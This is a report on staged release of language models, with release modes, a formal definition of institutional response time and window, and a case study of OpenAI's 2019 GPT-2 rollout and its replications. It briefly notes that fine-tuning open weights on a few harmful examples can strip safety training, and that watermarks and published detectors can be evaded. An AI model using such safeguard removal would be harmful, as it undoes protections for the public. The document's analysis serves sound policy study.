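# Staged release of language models and the time institutions have to respond

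## How language models are released, from staff use to downloadable weights

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous quantities of text. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion.

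Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to go through someone who can, usually by one of two channels. With an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging data between programs, a programmer's software sends a request to the model on the developer's servers and gets the output back. A chat interface is a website or app, such as ChatGPT, where a person types in ordinary language and reads the reply. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from the system around it. A chat product adds a user interface, standing instructions that shape the replies, usage logs and often a filter for unwanted content. The same model may therefore behave rather differently for two people who use it through different channels.

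A release mode is the developer's choice of who may use a model, through what channel and with which functions. Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with time between them to learn and adjust.

### Six release modes

At first, only the company's staff can use a model. Employees can use and even retrain it as far as the company allows, and the company can switch it off at will. Outsiders learn only what the company publishes. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) cites Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the public knew about but could not use. Solaiman warns that companies can pick flattering samples when they announce such models. In the most extreme cases, only a small group inside the company knows the model exists.

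Vetted-partner access opens the model to named organisations that the developer has chosen for a purpose, such as defending software or testing for dangerous abilities. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently gave a new model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and shared their details with the authorities. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20.

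Partners' access depends on the terms they agree to, and outside testers sometimes get more than the public ever will. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out graded levels of access for these testers. One level includes fine-tuning (further training on new examples to change how the model behaves) without filters, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each piece of its output. Companies have granted both in the past, but none appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice. The developer can end a partner's access by closing the account, though it cannot fully see whether partners share passwords or screens with others.

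With restricted API access, programmers apply for access and the provider approves some of them. OpenAI opened GPT-3 this way in June 2020, at first for queries only. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can log requests, cap how many each customer sends, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Outsiders can still learn details the provider has not disclosed. Solaiman notes that researchers used a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through the API.

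An open API lets programmers use the model without applying for access. They sign up, pay by the volume of text and start building, often within limits on age or country. This is one form of general availability, the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model. The provider can still block accounts, and it can also change the model without notice, which is awkward for customers who have built on it. But when a company puts the model inside its own app, the provider sees little of what the app's users do with it, because they deal with the company rather than the provider.

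A public interface opens the model to everyone else, with no programming or approval required. Users can do little beyond typing a request and reading the answer. They also may not know about content filters or other systems between them and the model, and a filter can give them a skewed idea of what the model itself would produce. The developer can withdraw a public interface quickly. In 2022, Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation.

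Releasing open weights is the only mode of release that a developer cannot reverse. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own or rented machines, study its internals and fine-tune it. Some research on how models work internally needs this access because an API does not expose enough. People can also use it to remove safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users. Copies elsewhere survive, and a developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

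### Solaiman's gradient and later work on access

Solaiman's paper is the usual reference for this kind of list. It sorts systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system and harder for the developer to control the risks.

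Staff-only use corresponds to "fully closed" on Solaiman's gradient, a public interface to "hosted", and open weights to "downloadable". Solaiman's order differs from this section's only in putting the chat window before the API. The gradient ranks releases by how much of a system outsiders can access, and a chat window gives them less access than an API that permits fine-tuning. If releases are ranked by how many people can use the model, the chat window comes after the API, since far more people can use a chat window than can program. For a school or a bank judging how soon a new model will affect it, audience size is probably the better guide.

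Solaiman's scheme treats who gets access as a separate decision from the level of release. Hosted, API and downloadable systems can each be gated or public, and both vetted-partner access and restricted API access count as gated. Gating works least well for downloads, because people who have the file can pass it on. "Staged" is an odd level to include, since it describes a schedule rather than a degree of openness. Solaiman classifies GPT-2 as staged because of how OpenAI first released it, but notes that it might now belong under "downloadable".

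Bengio and colleagues use a seven-row version with no row for staging. It separates APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that do not, and divides downloadable models by what comes with the weights and what the licence permits. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and code. Solaiman classed BLOOM, a multilingual model from the research community BigScience, as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues place it one step below because its licence restricts use.

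These levels describe what a developer permits, which can differ a good deal from what people are able to do. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) examine this gap in *Beyond Release*. They call a component "available" once the developer has released it, and "accessible" to a given person only if that person can use it. They divide accessibility into three parts: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (for example, whether the model handles the user's language or a document of the length they need).

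Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running it locally with the weights stored at reduced precision takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers. At the original precision, the chips cost at least $300,000. For most people, a closed model offered through a free chat window is much easier to use.

Hardware is a weaker barrier than those prices suggest. Other companies host large open-weight models and sell access by the token (a word or fragment of one). In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B cost about $5 per million input tokens. Small models trained to imitate R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, run on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues point out that a well-equipped team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Hardware costs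 therefore slow the first modification much more than they slow the spread of the modified model.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes schemes like Solaiman's for leaving each developer to decide about its own interface. It proposes that regulators instead run the tiers, which would be based on the user's purpose.

### Three meanings of "staged release"

OpenAI adopted the phrase "staged release" in May 2019. MIT Technology Review reported that year that it meant publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2, leading up to the full model. This is the oldest sense of the phrase, and it applied to weights that people could download and keep. Outsiders could study weaker versions while OpenAI withheld the strongest one.

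By the time Zach Stein-Perlman wrote the forum post *Staged release*, which was online by June 2024, most discussion concerned models that developers offered only through an API. Stein-Perlman complained that the term "staged release" had grown vaguer and had "no precise definition" for such models. It could still mean releasing a weaker version first, but it could also mean starting with fewer users or with fewer functions, such as by disabling fine-tuning or plug-ins.

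Releasing a model to a few users first limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of staged release in which a small, selected group of companies gets access to a hosted model, so that the provider can update or shut down every running copy if something goes wrong. Those companies use the full model, so they can learn things about its behavior that a smaller version would not show.

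Developers can also hold back some functions, which removes some routes to misuse even if the model is open to a large audience from the first day. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked developers to do this for models that might help with misuse more than anything already released. Developers would start without offering fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or would offer them only to users they trust or can watch closely.

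A developer can combine these approaches. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each step gave more people access and let them do more with the model. Z.AI could not reverse the last step, so it had to learn whatever it hoped to learn from staging before it published the weights.

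Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release mattered much, because few releases moved the frontier far and a small jump in ability hardly needs smoothing. Stein-Perlman also thought staging would be unnecessary if a developer tested well for dangerous abilities, left a safety margin, made the model hard to trick and monitored its use. But Stein-Perlman thought no company was yet doing all those things very well, and expected staging to matter more once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse. A commenter replied that open weights were a second crux, since staging at least means not publishing the weights immediately.

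The doubt was reasonable at the time but is much less convincing now. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. That is close to the condition under which Stein-Perlman said staging would matter more. Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one over successive releases. A series of modest improvements may therefore need as much care as one large improvement, although it is less obvious at which release that care should begin.

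### Main releases, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Model | Release mode |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Open weights, in four sizes, smallest first |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Restricted API access |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Public interface |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open weights |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | Open weights |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Open weights |
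| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Vetted-partner access |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Vetted-partner access, with broader access to follow |
| By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Vetted-partner access, then an API, then open weights |

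## What response time is and how a release changes it

Institutions need time to respond to a new AI capability, and how a developer releases a model affects both how soon they can start and how long they have. The definitions below are based on dates, which makes it easier to compare a bank with a legislature, or a release in 2019 with one in 2026. They are meant for the cases in later sections and are not an established standard, though researchers have modelled release in similar terms.

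### Response time and the response window

An institution's response time, R, runs from the first credible notice of a capability to a working measure against the harm it could do. It has four stages:

R = access + assessment + decision + implementation

In the access stage, the institution obtains the model or evidence about it that is good enough to act on. It then assesses what the capability means for its own work, decides on a measure, and puts it in place. The stages can overlap, so the dates dividing them are often approximate.

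*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar cycle in three steps: assess the risks, assess possible responses, then implement some of them and measure how well they work. Access is a separate stage in this report because the release mode affects it most directly.

The end point of a response time depends on whose response is being measured. When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, its response is complete, but a hospital that runs the software is exposed until it installs the fix. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measures how fast companies issue fixes and cautions that this does not show when, or whether, users installed them. A hasty rule that an institution soon withdraws is better treated as part of the assessment than as the end point.

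The response window, W, is the time an institution has before people nobody has vetted can use the capability:

W = the earliest of (general availability, a rival's equivalent, equivalent open weights, a leak) − the date of first credible notice

A response is in time when R is no greater than W.

Each of a model's capabilities has its own window, W. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a rival model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. The window would then have closed for the first capability but still be open for the second. A calculated W is an upper limit, because someone may have stolen the model earlier and would have no reason to announce it.

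Credible notice might be a published test result, a government briefing or a well-supported forecast. A rumour that some company has a powerful model would not count, because an institution could not base plans on it.

### An example with invented dates

Suppose that on 2 March a developer announces a model that can find serious flaws in banking software. It publishes test results and gives ten partners access. A banking regulator is not one of them and gets a detailed briefing on 23 March, 21 days after the announcement. Its experts need another 42 days, until 4 May, to work out which banks are most at risk. On 1 June, 28 days later, the regulator orders closer monitoring and faster repairs. The banks have both measures working by 31 August, 91 days after the order. The response time, R, is 21 + 42 + 28 + 91 = 182 days.

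The developer plans to open the model to all customers on 1 December. But a rival releases an equally capable model on 15 September, and equivalent open weights follow in January. No copy leaks. The earliest of these dates is 15 September, so W is 197 days, and the regulator has 15 days to spare.

A small bank in another country first hears of the capability on 20 April, which leaves it a window of 148 days before the rival's release. If it also needs 182 days to respond, it finishes on 19 October, 34 days after the release.

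If the developer had instead put the model in a public chat window on 2 March, without warning, the regulator could have tried it that day, which would have cut R from 182 days to 161. But W would have fallen from 197 days to zero, so the banks would have been exposed for 161 days. Immediate public release could still be the better policy, but only if it greatly shortened the later stages or if little harm occurred in the meantime.

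### What each release mode changes

| Release mode | Effect on response time | Effect on the response window |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes | Starts only when someone gives credible notice |
| Vetted-partner access | Partners can test at once; others rely on reports | Stays open unless a rival, open weights or a leak closes it |
| Restricted API access | Approved applicants can test; others wait | Stays open, but more users mean more chances of a leak |
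| Open API | Anyone who can program can test | Closes on the release date |
| Public interface | Anyone can try the model | Closes on the release date |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware can test in depth and build on the model | Closes on the release date, and the developer cannot undo it |

Withdrawing an API or chat interface after release limits the harm but does not lengthen W. If the developer releases the model but withholds one function, institutions still have time to respond to that function.

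How a model is released has less effect on the decision and implementation stages. A legislature has to pass a bill and a hospital has to schedule downtime whether the model is public or not. Release can still affect these stages indirectly, for example if public alarm moves an item up the agenda, or if partners use the model to write repairs for everyone else.

Institutions also get notice of a release on different dates. According to Mosk, the launch partners for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were using it in March 2026, before the public announcement on 7 April. A partner may therefore be well into its assessment when a school or a small company first reads about the model in the news. Because the same release can give some institutions enough time to respond and others too little, later sections give each institution's notice date separately where it is on record.

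### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The difficulty of timing a response predates language models. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the dilemma of control. He argued that people could control a technology early on, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

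Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. These included keeping several technical options open, favouring decisions that can later be corrected, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. By that standard, a hosted model is a better early step than open weights, because the developer can still change course after learning more. Staged release in general is an attempt to learn about a model's effects before it becomes difficult to control.

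Legal scholars call a related difficulty the pacing problem: technology changes faster than legal institutions do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says lawmakers must choose between "reckless action" without enough facts and "paralysis". Writing broad rules that do not mention any particular technology has a mixed record as a solution. The drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried it, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, whose rapid rollout outpaced policy, so many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

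The pacing problem comes mostly from the decision and implementation parts of R. A legislature that needs three years to respond cannot finish in a six-month window, although six months may be plenty for a software maintainer. Staging a release could still help the legislature start sooner, or give faster institutions time to put temporary measures in place.

In both of the views that follow, people learn about a technology late, and it becomes harder to control over time. The views differ on whether institutions mainly lack time or experience with the technology.

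### The case that restriction buys time

On the first view, the harm waits while defenders prepare. This requires a period in which a capability exists but few people have it, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a period tends to occur. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing power for training:

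p = f(i)

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so it takes less money each year to reach a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach them later.

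Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Society can use this time to pass rules, control physical inputs such as laboratory equipment, or build defences with the more advanced models. Publishing the weights of a model that has the capability ends the period immediately.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop held soon after GPT-3's release, where participants suggested that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. The participants wanted the leading companies to use that time to set norms for the field.

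The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues for lengthening the buffer and using it to strengthen defences, rather than trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. A task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and become increasingly invasive.

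Toner gives two ways to lengthen the response period. Developers can delay wide availability so that it ends later, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities better so that it starts earlier. The second method requires no restrictions. Toner judged in 2025 that the period had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because tests by leading companies clearly pointed toward this ability.

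Bernardi and colleagues' paper is about what institutions should do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. For example, a criminal might use a model to write phishing emails tailored to a company's staff. Without changing the model, the company could make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, or limit the damage after a break-in, such as by planting false documents among the real ones.

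Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to respond. They also explain why responses are slow even when experts agree on what to do. Many organisations have to understand the problem, some lack the money or technical staff to act, and some measures require countries to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. This example supports giving institutions more time, but it also suggests that many of them would not use it well.

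Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument for software security in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their model, a laboratory chooses a release policy, and then a defender races to fix a set of software flaws before an attacker exploits them. The defender has to find a flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, build a working exploit and use it. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

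If both sides get a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has more steps to complete. Withholding the model from both leaves them equal at the older level. Releasing it to the defender first gives the defender a capability advantage, which improves its position in Landolt and colleagues' formal model. They find that early release to the defender remains the laboratory's best choice across the range of values they tried. They obtained the values for AI capabilities from a panel of language models used in place of human experts, so the result supports the logic more than it supports any particular length of delay.

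Their model leaves out the possibility that the attacker gets an equivalent from somewhere else. Commey includes it. Selected defenders receive a model at time zero and finish deploying protection at a random time, at an average rate of μ per year. Attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and the developer releases the model publicly after τ years. The early access is useful only if deployment comes before both the substitute and the public release, which is close to requiring that R be no greater than W. The probability is:

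μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months to find a substitute (λ = 4), and the developer holds the model back for a year (τ = 1). The defenders then have about an 11% chance of finishing first. Even if the developer never released the model, that chance could not exceed one in nine. Commey concludes that the length of the delay can hide "a nearly empty window". The defenders' speed relative to the attackers' matters more.

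### The case for early exposure

Restriction can also backfire in Commey's model. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a restricted language model faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction delays the defenders more. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains a small software project usually cannot.

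*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) favours giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, but concedes that restrictions cannot fully keep similar capabilities from adversaries. It also observes that developers have focused more on preventing misuse than on getting defenders to use their models.

The more general argument is that institutions do not prepare for what they have not seen. OpenAI has made this case for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems so that the company and society can learn from each one. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and regulate it. The essay also said that most expert predictions about the field had been wrong, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult".

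OpenAI's 2025 essay *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. If powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers would have to be extremely cautious beforehand, and the essay gives the initial withholding of GPT-2 as an example of that approach. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

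Exposure could shorten R in several ways. Anyone can test a public model, so the access stage almost disappears. Officials who have used a system may also understand a briefing about it sooner. And some evidence does not exist until people use a model at scale. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish information that testers can gather before deployment from information about actual use and incidents. Releasing a model only to staff produces no information about how the public uses it or what incidents result, and a small group of partners may use it quite differently from everyone else.

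Wide access also brings in more defenders. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let people build local defences and shared safety tools without depending on a central provider. They add that this lowers overall risk only if defences spread faster than capabilities improve and attackers gain access. In their framework, whether a model is acceptable to release can depend on how well prepared society is.

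A study of ordinary software flaws gives some empirical support to the idea that publicity speeds action. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that public disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. But a faster patch does not necessarily mean less harm. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw could rise by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. A software flaw also has an identifiable owner who can repair it, whereas no single body can fix the effects of a chatbot on schools.

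Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected the account of its history that the company gave in a 2025 essay. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the essay tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a serious objection because, under iterative deployment, much of the evidence arrives only after release. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to believe that releasing them is good for safety.

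OpenAI itself has put limits on the argument for learning from release. In its 2023 essay, it said it wanted society to learn "while the stakes are relatively low" and acknowledged that the balance could shift against continuous deployment. In its 2025 essay, it said it may limit some models to trusted users. Learning from release works when each step is small and people can recover from the mistakes it reveals, so the argument is much weaker for publishing a model whose first serious misuse could be catastrophic.

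### What would favour each view

The two views are less opposed than they appear, because a developer can give notice of a capability without giving everyone access to it. Software security already works this way. According to Landolt and colleagues, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the norm is to give the vendor 90 days, sometimes extended by 30, to respond before the details become public.

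The main question is therefore whether institutions act on a warning about something they cannot try for themselves. They sometimes do. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of the spread of AI that finds software flaws. But research agencies exist to look ahead, and a school district or a small bank may behave differently.

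If restricting a model gives institutions time to respond, they should start work soon after the model is announced, and a good share of them should finish before an equivalent becomes public. Institutions with early access should also accomplish things that similar institutions without it do not. For example, Mosk reports that firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed flaws as quickly as before. This view would be weaker if most institutions without early access did nothing until the public release, or if rivals matched the model before even those with early access had finished.

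If exposure prepares institutions better, serious work should begin only after public release and then go quickly, and the harm in the meantime should be small enough to recover from. If institutions that could use a model freely still took years to produce a working measure, that would count against this view, because lack of access could not explain the delay.

Commey lists other quantities a release review would need: how long each group would take to find a substitute, how many new users public access would enable, how quickly defenders deploy protection, and how much of the exposed population the selected defenders cover. Coverage is easy to overlook, but even if ten partners all deploy protection in time, thousands of organisations that run other software could remain unprotected.

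Comparing different models makes it hard to isolate the effect of release mode, because developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, and dangerous models also attract more official attention. A fast response to a restricted model might therefore reflect alarm about its abilities rather than how it was released. Comparing institutions with and without access to the same model avoids part of this problem, but developers usually give access to capable institutions, which might respond faster anyway.

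Another part of the case for exposure is that experience with one public model should help institutions respond faster to the next. A slow and messy reaction to the first model does not refute this. Evidence for it would be that the same kinds of institution respond faster to later models, and that those that used the earlier models heavily are ahead of those that did not.

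## Releasing smaller versions first: GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. Over the next nine months, the company published four versions, smallest first. This was the first deliberate staged release of a language model.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made basic mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

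| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect it |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing weights with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's output |

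OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many older accounts still use those numbers.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to release a smaller version first an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to limit who could reproduce the full model at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It also said the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and that governments should consider tracking the progress and spread of AI more systematically.

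In February, OpenAI refused to release the full GPT-2 model and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It introduced staged release in May, saying that this would give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". Before publishing the 355-million-parameter version, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and what users had done with the first model.

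OpenAI's internal reasons were more mixed. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, reports that some people who saw early samples urged OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such models in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

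OpenAI also wanted the release to serve as practice. A senior employee told Shevlane that researchers had to start changing their publication habits while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. GPT-2's release could therefore be useful practice even if it did not protect against fake news.

### How convincing readers found the text

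From May, OpenAI shared the larger models with selected outside researchers. By August it had four university partners. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the output after fine-tuning. According to Shevlane, the licence barred partners from passing the model on or using it outside the agreed project.

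The Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found news stories. Readers judged selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real newspaper articles. In an earlier group, whose results OpenAI reported in August, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

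These percentages describe a person working with GPT-2 rather than the model running unattended. For the August results, someone generated many samples and picked some to show readers, to simulate a real disinformation operation. OpenAI had estimated in February that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical ones. So a propagandist would still have needed staff to sift the output.

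Cornell also asked for scores out of ten. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. Staging by size makes this kind of comparison possible. But most of the gain came with the 774-million model, which anyone had been able to download for 11 weeks when OpenAI published the scores.

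Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had done so.

### How well software could detect it

Detection results depend on how a program chooses words from the model. At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. With pure sampling, the program draws from the whole list, so it occasionally picks an unlikely word. With top-k sampling, it draws only from the most likely words, perhaps the top 40. The text usually reads more smoothly, but it is easier to detect because human writers use unlikely words that top-k sampling excludes.

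OpenAI's simplest detectors used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Their accuracy on text from pure sampling fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy on top-k text was above 90% for every model size.

OpenAI then built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model, to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. It caught about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI found that training the detector on text from several sampling methods made it more reliable, as did training it on text from larger models. This was an argument for publishing the largest GPT-2, since defenders could use its output to train better detectors. Publishing the detector also helped people who wanted to evade it.

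OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work on its own, and had said in August that a practical system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 990.

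For several years, detectors fell well short of that standard. In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for text from newer models. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Some commercial detectors have since become much better. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best one they tested made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, though others did considerably worse.

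Some developers now watermark text as well, by nudging the model's choice of words into a pattern that software can recognise. Watermarking suits hosted models because the developer controls the sampling. Someone who has downloaded the weights can usually switch the watermark off.

### Signs of misuse

OpenAI also watched for people misusing the models it had released. By November, it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

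This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and a successful fake by definition goes unnoticed. OpenAI also withheld the most capable version for nearly the whole period. Its policy staff had few studies to go on. Shevlane recounts that in April 2019 one of them alarmed a senior colleague by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

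### Other groups catch up

OpenAI accepted that it could not withhold the model indefinitely. In its February announcement, it acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the work, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The effect of the delay depended on whether such groups also waited to release their models.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover, a GPT-2-style model specialised in fake news, along with software to detect its output. The project had taken less than two months. The team initially held back the largest Grover generator but published the training code, and Rowan Zellers, the lead author, gave the weights to researchers who emailed him. He vetted them largely by searching for their names on Google. Zellers told Shevlane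 that he thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers could not develop defences against models they could not study.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, spoke to him within a day and described the disinformation risks in more detail, but did not fully convince him.

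A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group concerned with the safety of far more powerful AI, then tried a different argument. He told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need a norm of letting each other take their time over a release. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. The model later turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.

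Two master's students at Brown University did publish a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues offered it for download in *OpenGPT-2* on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. They estimated that the replica cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and stressed that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. Shevlane notes that it generally scored slightly below OpenAI's largest model and above its second largest. One of the students thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

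In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of its text, such as posts from an online conspiracy forum. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was of little use to malicious actors because they could not steer it. CTRL removed much of that difficulty two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2.

If the Brown replica counts as an equivalent, the response window was 189 days. Under OpenAI's own schedule, it would have been 264 days. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious actors by about four to seven months and calls it "a partial success".

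Several companies did wait. Hugging Face, then developing a conversational AI product, followed OpenAI's schedule. So did the Israeli company AI21 Labs, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news. The chipmaker Nvidia trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code but not the weights. Shevlane suggests that companies were easier to coordinate than universities because their managers can block a publication and their public relations staff worry about bad press.

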